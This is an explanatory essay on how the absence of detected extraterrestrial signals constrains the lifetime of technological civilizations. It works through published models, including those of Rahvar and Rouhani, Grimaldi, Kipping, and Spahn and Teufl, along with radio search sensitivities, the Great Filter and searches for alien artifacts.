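In Blanco and colleagues' model, societies use resources at the same rate however often they collapse. If the Living with the Land society learned to use resources 20% more slowly after each collapse, it would be active for 49% of the first 1,000 years instead of 38%. Each active period would be 25% longer than the one before. After 20 collapses, it would stay active for about 2,000 years at a time, and its duty cycle would climb towards 100% instead of falling towards 19%. A modest ability to learn therefore changes the long-term result more than most of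 the inputs they varied, but nobody has measured how well societies learn from collapse.

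## What the absence of detected signals says about lifetimes

Nobody has confirmed a signal from another civilization in more than 60 years of searching. Several authors have used this silence to set an upper limit on L, because if civilizations lasted long enough, so many would exist at once that we should have noticed one. The strength of the limit depends on how many civilizations would have to exist for us to notice one, and on how much our searches could have detected.

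### A limit of 5,000 years

Rahvar and Rouhani assume that the Galaxy has a million habitable planets, that each stays habitable for 5 billion years, and that every one of them produces a technological civilization once in that time. A civilization then arises every 5,000 years on average, so

$$N = 10^6 \times \frac{L}{5 \times 10^9} = \frac{L}{5{,}000}$$

N reaches 1 when L is 5,000 years. Since we know of no civilization except our own, they conclude that, if their assumptions hold, civilizations typically last no longer than 5,000 years.

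However, an expected number of 1 still leaves a 37% chance that there are no others, so an empty Galaxy would not be surprising. Rejecting a value of L with 95% confidence requires that chance to fall to 5%, which happens when N is about 3. The limit on L is then 15,000 years.

Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to 10 million habitable planets plausible, and this matters more than the correction.

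| Habitable planets | Share that produce technology | Limit on L at 95% confidence, years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | all | 1,500 |
| 1 million | all | 15,000 |
| 100,000 | all | 150,000 |
| 1 million | one in 1,000 | 15 million |

The last row shows how much depends on biology. Rahvar and Rouhani describe their result as a constraint under optimistic assumptions, not a prediction.

They also argue that two civilizations that exist at the same time would need lifetimes of about 100,000 years to find each other, so lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years are consistent with the silence. But if several civilizations can exist at once without noticing one another, the silence does not require N to be 1, and the 5,000-year limit is no longer justified. The 100,000-year threshold is also too strict for signals. Visits and conversations require long lifetimes, but we can detect a civilization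 that lasted only 5,000 years if its signal is passing Earth now.

### One moment from each place

The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so the light reaching us now left its sources at various times over the past 100,000 years. To support their limit, Rahvar and Rouhani argue from this that we have a "complete census" of the Galaxy's activity over that period, and that signals from any civilization that broadcast during it should be arriving here today.

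This is wrong because we see each place at only one moment in its past. We now see a star 20,000 light years away as it was 20,000 years ago. Suppose a civilization there began transmitting 30,000 years ago and stopped 5,000 years later. Its signals passed Earth between 10,000 and 5,000 years ago, when nobody here had a radio telescope.

If one new civilization arose every 5,000 years, 20 would have arisen in the past 100,000 years. If each transmitted for 5,000 years, signals from only about one of them would be passing Earth now.

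In Grimaldi (2023), in *Inferring the rate of technosignatures from 60 yr of nondetection*, each transmission is a shell that expands at the speed of light and is as thick as the distance light travels while the transmitter is on. If P is the production rate, the chance that no shell touches Earth during a search of τ years is approximately

$$e^{-P(L+\tau)}$$

This chance is at least 5% only if P(L + τ) is at most about 3. If L is much longer than the 60 years of searching, the silence limits P × L, which is N. If L is much shorter, the silence limits the production rate P to at most about five civilizations a century and barely constrains L.

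Grimaldi's main calculation removes L by assuming that no signal was passing Earth when the searches began. The searches could then have detected only signals that arrived later, and the rate of new arrivals does not depend on how long each signal lasts. He finds, with 95% probability, that the Galaxy produces no more than a few transmissions a century. The upper limit ranges from one to five, depending on which of three starting assumptions about the rate he uses. The median wait for the next signal to reach Earth is between 60 and 1,800 years.

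These results apply only if no signal, detected or not, has reached Earth. If one civilization arose each year, as the Green Bank participants roughly estimated, signals would almost certainly be reaching Earth now without our searches detecting them.

### What searches could have heard

*Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far away we could detect a copy of our own technology with an hour of observation on the planned first stage of the Square Kilometre Array. The table combines its results with the ranges of other telescopes.

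| Transmitter | Telescope | Range, light years |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager space probe | Square Kilometre Array | 0.97 |
| all of Earth's 4G mobile networks | Square Kilometre Array | 4 |
| NASA's signals to its distant spacecraft | Square Kilometre Array | 65 |
| Arecibo's planetary radar | Allen Telescope Array | 32 to 79 |
| Arecibo's planetary radar | Green Bank Telescope | 415 |
| Arecibo's planetary radar | FAST, in China | 1,900 |
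| Arecibo's planetary radar | Square Kilometre Array | 12,000 |

The same radar has very different ranges partly because the searches differ in observing time and channel width. The figure of 12,000 light years assumes an hour on each target and extremely narrow frequency channels, while the Green Bank search spent 150 seconds on each scan and used channels 300 times wider. Of the transmitters in the table, only the mobile networks send signals in most directions all the time, and their range does not quite reach the nearest star. The radar's much longer ranges apply only along its narrow beam.

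The Green Bank figure comes from *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot 2026). Margot's team recorded about 100 million candidate signals from the directions of more than 70,000 stars and traced all of them to human technology. From this he concludes, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 6.3 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light years have a transmitter that his search could detect. To be detected from 20,000 light years away, a transmitter has to be about 2,300 times as powerful as Arecibo's radar.

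The calculation uses the rule of three, as does the correction to Rahvar and Rouhani's limit. If a search of n stars finds nothing, the fraction of stars with a detectable transmitter is below about 3/n. Margot assumes each transmitter points at Earth all the time. If each pointed here only 1% of the time, the limit would be 100 times weaker.

*Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) gives a tighter limit for equally powerful transmitters. A radio telescope pointed at one star would also pick up signals from the many stars behind it. The study used a model of the Galaxy to estimate that 1,229 observations by the Breakthrough Listen project had covered about 6.2 million stars. It concluded that at most 1 in 100,000 star systems within about 8,000 light years has such a transmitter. This limit applies only to signals whose frequency barely drifts, but a planet's motion normally causes drift.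 In Margot's simulation, a widely used method of analysis detected only about a quarter of the signals drifting by 2 hertz per second.

Most searches also look only for signals in a very narrow range of frequencies, because nature does not produce them. Much of our own technology now spreads its power over a wide range. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, used an existing radio survey of the sky to look for wideband signals from stars within about 330 light years. Radio sources seemed to match 51 of the stars, but 50 of these sources were known natural emitters and the other turned out not to be at the star. For a typical star, the search would have detected steady emission only if it was at least about a million times as strong as Earth's total radio leakage, so it could easily have missed a society like ours around every star in the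 sample.

### The fraction of the haystack

Astronomers often express how much they have searched as a fraction of a "cosmic haystack", whose dimensions include position, frequency, signal strength and how often a signal repeats. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) compared the fraction covered by several large radio programmes to the volume of a hot tub or small swimming pool relative to that of all Earth's oceans.

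The fraction also depends on L. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (Margot, Croft and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier estimate by the astronomer Jill Tarter and colleagues of between $5 \times 10^{-26}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-18}$. The lower figure is for a transmitter that lasts 100 years, and the higher is for one that lasts 3 billion years. A transmitter that stays on longer is more likely to be on while we are listening, so the same observations cover more of the haystack.

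The newest figure comes from *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (Sheikh, Hort and colleagues, 2026), which describes a survey of about four years with the Allen Telescope Array. The survey covers the part of the sky directly opposite the Sun. Anyone there would see Earth pass in front of the Sun, and might think that a natural time to send us a message. Three nights of trial observations found nothing. The full survey should cover between $5.1 \times 10^{-21}$ and $3.1 \times 10^{-20}$ of the haystack, equivalent to about 7 to 43 litres of the oceans.

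These fractions show that searches so far have covered only a small part of what civilizations might be sending, but they don't give the probability that those searches would have found a signal. That probability depends on how common signals are, which nobody knows. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) also criticizes the measure for giving too much weight to high frequencies.

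Signals may have reached Earth without anyone recognizing them. Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, asked whether this would improve our chances of finding one now. A detection within a few hundred light years would be likely only if Earth had received an implausible number of unnoticed signals since 1960, possibly more than there are habitable planets in that region. He expects better prospects at several thousand light years, although even there only a few signals would be detectable.

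### Why silence cannot limit L alone

Let s be the share of civilizations with signals now passing Earth that our searches would have noticed. The expected number of detections is N × s, so silence requires roughly

$$P \times L \times s \le 3$$

(Tsumura gets 2.75 instead of 3 with a slightly different statistical model.) The absence of detected signals therefore limits only the product of abundance, lifetime and detectability. A low production rate, short lifetimes or hard-to-detect signals would explain it equally well.

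Rahvar and Rouhani's limit implicitly sets s to 1. The next table keeps their production rate of one civilization every 5,000 years but bases s on the results of real searches. Its figures rest on the generous assumptions that every civilization runs a steady transmitter thousands of times as powerful as Arecibo's radar and that the Galaxy has 100 billion stars.

| What the silence is taken to mean | Limit on N | Limit on L, years |
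|---|---|---|
| no other civilization exists | 3 | 15,000 |
| nothing in the 2025 analysis of Breakthrough Listen data | 1 million | 5 billion |
| nothing in Margot's search | 6.3 million | 31 billion |

A limit of 5 billion years does not constrain lifetimes here, because they assume a planet stays habitable for only that long. Even if all of their million planets had powerful transmitters running today, Margot's search would more likely than not have found nothing.

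If civilizations arise at a higher rate, the searches begin to constrain their lifetimes. Sagan's estimate of a million civilizations, for example, is at the limit set by the Breakthrough Listen data. After six decades, radio searches have only just begun to test that estimate, and only if the civilizations run enormous transmitters continuously.

### The Great Filter and simple life

Hanson's explanation for why no civilization has visibly spread through space is that at least one step on the way to doing so is very unlikely. He calls this barrier the Great Filter. It is behind us if the most unlikely step is the origin of life, but still ahead if that step is surviving with advanced technology.

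In 2008, Nick Bostrom wrote that he hoped searches of Mars would find no life, because independent life there would show that life starts easily, and the unlikely step would then have to come later.

Suppose the filter is equally likely to be the origin of life, the evolution of complex cells, the evolution of intelligence, or survival after that. The chance that it is ahead of us is then 25%. Finding simple life that arose independently would rule out the first option and raise the chance to 33%. Finding complex animals would raise it to 50%. Simple life would be only moderately bad news in this example, because the filter could still be either of the two steps between microbes and us. Finding life on Mars might not change the chance at all, since rocks knocked off one planet can carry microbes to the other, and life on both might have a single origin.

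The usual reply to the filter argument is that we had no good reason to expect a crowded Galaxy. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord showed that fully accounting for our uncertainty about the origin of life already gives a substantial chance that we are alone, whatever the value of L. If we are alone, we can explain the silence without assuming that civilizations are short-lived.

A small example shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose civilizations arise either often or almost never, and L is either long or short, with an even chance of each. Suppose also that we would certainly have noticed a Galaxy in which civilizations arise often and last long. Detecting no signals then rules out only that combination.

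| Chance that civilizations arise often, before considering the silence | The same chance afterwards | Chance that L is long, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 5% | 47% |

The absence of detected signals is strong evidence for a short L only if one is already confident that civilizations arise often. For someone who doubts this, the probability of a long L barely changes from its original 50%. In Bostrom's inference, finding independent life elsewhere moves people to a higher row of the table by making frequent civilizations more believable. All three results would be weaker if we could have missed a crowded Galaxy, and the radio searches suggest we could have.

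### Hart, Tipler and a universe full of probes

Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 argued from the fact that no extraterrestrial civilization has taken over Earth. Tipler imagined probes that build copies of themselves from local materials and send the copies on to other stars. According to *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life* (Williams, 2026), such probes could cross the Galaxy in 300,000 to 20 million years, which is short compared with the Galaxy's age. Hart and Tipler concluded that no other technological civilization has ever arisen in the Galaxy.

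Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that the two had overestimated how fast such expansion would be and had no reason to assume it would be unlimited. They suggested that others might have deliberately left the Solar System alone because intelligence was evolving here, or that some civilizations might build probes to hunt down self-copying ones. In later simulations, such hunters did not reduce the number of probes by much. A rule to leave us alone would also be hard to enforce, because a single civilization could break it. A better objection is that settlement may spread unevenly and leave large empty regions, one of which could include the Sun. This seems more likely for living settlers, who need suitable planets, than for machines that can use almost any rock.

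The argument limits the number of civilizations that have ever launched probes, rather than N. We can detect a signal only while it is passing Earth, but one successful probe launch at any time in the past few billion years could have left probes here. A civilization therefore needs to last only long enough to launch probes once.

Short lifetimes could explain why none did, but only if they were very short. Rahvar and Rouhani's assumptions imply that about a million civilizations have arisen over 5 billion years. Suppose that each has the same constant hazard, that launching probes takes 1,000 years of development, and that every civilization that lasts this long does it. For the expected number of launches to be below 3, the average lifetime would have to be under about 79 years:

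$$10^6 \times e^{-1{,}000/L} < 3$$

This calculation fails if even a small minority of civilizations is much safer than the rest. Launches seem more likely to be rare because few civilizations arise or few want to launch than because practically all civilizations end so early.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extended the argument to the whole universe. In his model, each galaxy has a small, constant chance per year of producing what he calls an infection, which could be probes or anything else that spreads and prevents new observers from arising. The infection expands at a fixed speed and takes over every galaxy it reaches. If space were not expanding, the expected number of infections to reach a given galaxy would be about

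$$\frac{\pi}{3}\, n_G\, \lambda\, u^3\, T^4$$

where $n_G$ is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, λ is the rate at which each produces infections, u is the speed and T is the time since infections became possible. Three powers of T come from the growing volume, and the fourth from the growing number of infections that have started.

Kipping's full calculation accounts for the expansion of space. Infections that spread at a tenth of the speed of light and could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang would have filled half the universe by now if just one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. With a later start of 7.3 billion years, one galaxy in 240,000 would be needed. At nearly the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

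If each galaxy has a million civilizations and one galaxy in a million has a launch, there is one launch per trillion civilizations. Under the same assumptions as before, L would have to be about 36 years for short lifetimes alone to make launches that rare. Kipping's result therefore makes short lifetimes an even less convincing explanation on their own. It puts little constraint on L in general, because his model doesn't include lifetimes. Civilizations could last millions of years on average if almost none of them launch anything of this kind.

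Kipping also discusses a problem with using our existence as evidence. If infections prevent new observers from arising, every observer lives in a region that infections have not reached, even in a universe that is 99.9% full. We could not then infer from our own region how full the rest is. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours theories with more observers, he finds that the most likely filled fraction is about 63%. Infections would have to be common enough for civilizations to arise often, but not so common that they leave no room. The answer therefore depends on an unresolved philosophical dispute, although the calculation of how easily infections spread does not.

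### A simulation of 65 years of listening

In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (November 2026) asked how likely it is that a signal would have reached Earth during the 65 years in which we could have received one. In their simulation, each habitable planet moves at random between four stages, and can fall back to an earlier one: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which it can send and receive signals. The average length of the Space Age is their version of L.

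In their main example, which follows Earth's history, life takes 500 million years to appear, intelligence another 4 billion and technology another million. The Space Age lasts 1,000 years, and a fifth of all stars have a habitable planet. The chance that at least one signal has reached us is 23% if signals are detectable from 500 light years away, about 5% at 300 light years and 0.2% at 100 light years.

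They then tried 100,000 random combinations of these values for each of several assumptions about the fraction of stars with habitable planets. Across all combinations, the median chance of contact was below 7% if 10% of stars have a habitable planet and below 42% if 60% do. Among combinations in which technology takes about as long to appear as it did on Earth, the median was below 3.4%. In some combinations, the chance stayed below 5% even with a Space Age of 10,000 years. Spahn and Teufl conclude that we should expect this silence if Earth is typical.

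This conclusion depends partly on the range of L used in the simulation. No Space Age in it lasts longer than 10,000 years on average, and in the full set half are shorter than about 320 years. The simulation shows that short lifetimes are compatible with silence, which few people doubted, but it does not test whether long ones are too.

Their main example can be extended to do so. At an L of 1,000 years, the expected number of signals is about 0.27. This number grows roughly in proportion to L and would reach 3 at about 12,000 years, so a complete absence of signals out to 500 light years would rule out a longer L.

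That is close to the corrected limit of 15,000 years from Rahvar and Rouhani's assumptions, although the two calculations have little in common. Spahn and Teufl's example implies 20 billion habitable planets in the Galaxy, 20,000 times as many as Rahvar and Rouhani assume, but counts only signals from the nearest two million stars. The effects of these two differences almost cancel out.

The simulation also assumes that we would have noticed any signal from any direction since the 1960s. Real searches have covered far less than that, so the chance of a detection is lower than the chance of contact. This strengthens the claim that the silence is unsurprising and weakens any limit on L.

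### Looking for what civilizations leave behind

Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, also finds that many civilizations could exist even though we have detected no radio signals. He sets the first six factors of the Drake equation so that one civilization arises each year, and takes L to be 1,000 years. About 1,000 civilizations would exist now, or one for every 100 million stars. Crawford places the nearest several thousand light years away, while Prantzos's formula gives a typical distance of about 2,500 light years. Our searches could have missed a civilization at either distance.

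But one new civilization a year also means that about 10 billion have arisen over the Galaxy's history, roughly one for every ten stars. Crawford finds it odd that none of them ever interfered with Earth. He thinks the most plausible explanations are that they are deliberately hiding from us or that technological civilizations have always been very rare. He doubts that they are hiding, because many independent civilizations would all have to follow the same rule, and he suspects that one or more of the biological steps is very unlikely. Short lifetimes do not explain the lack of interference, since even civilizations that lasted only 1,000 years might have had time to visit.

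Crawford therefore recommends looking for objects as well as signals. A radio search succeeds only if the signal passes Earth while we are listening, but an object on the Moon could have been there for billions of years. Such objects could include debris from industry in space as well as spacecraft sent here on purpose. Starlight would push the smallest specks of debris out between the stars, and some would drift into the Solar System. Even a civilization that wanted to hide might be unable to keep these specks from escaping. Crawford suggests searching lunar soil for specks of unusual alloys a thousandth of a millimetre across. He is less hopeful about giant structures around stars, which may break up fairly soon once nobody maintains them.

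Objects could also help to separate L from the production rate, P, which signals alone cannot do. The number of active civilizations is P × L, and the number that have ever arisen is P multiplied by the time over which they have been arising. Dividing the first number by the second cancels P and leaves L as a fraction of that time. In Crawford's example, 1,000 civilizations are active out of 10 billion that have arisen over 10 billion years, so L is 1,000 years. This method would require detecting both signals and debris, and estimating how much debris a typical civilization produces. That estimate would be difficult, because a long-lived civilization would probably leave more.
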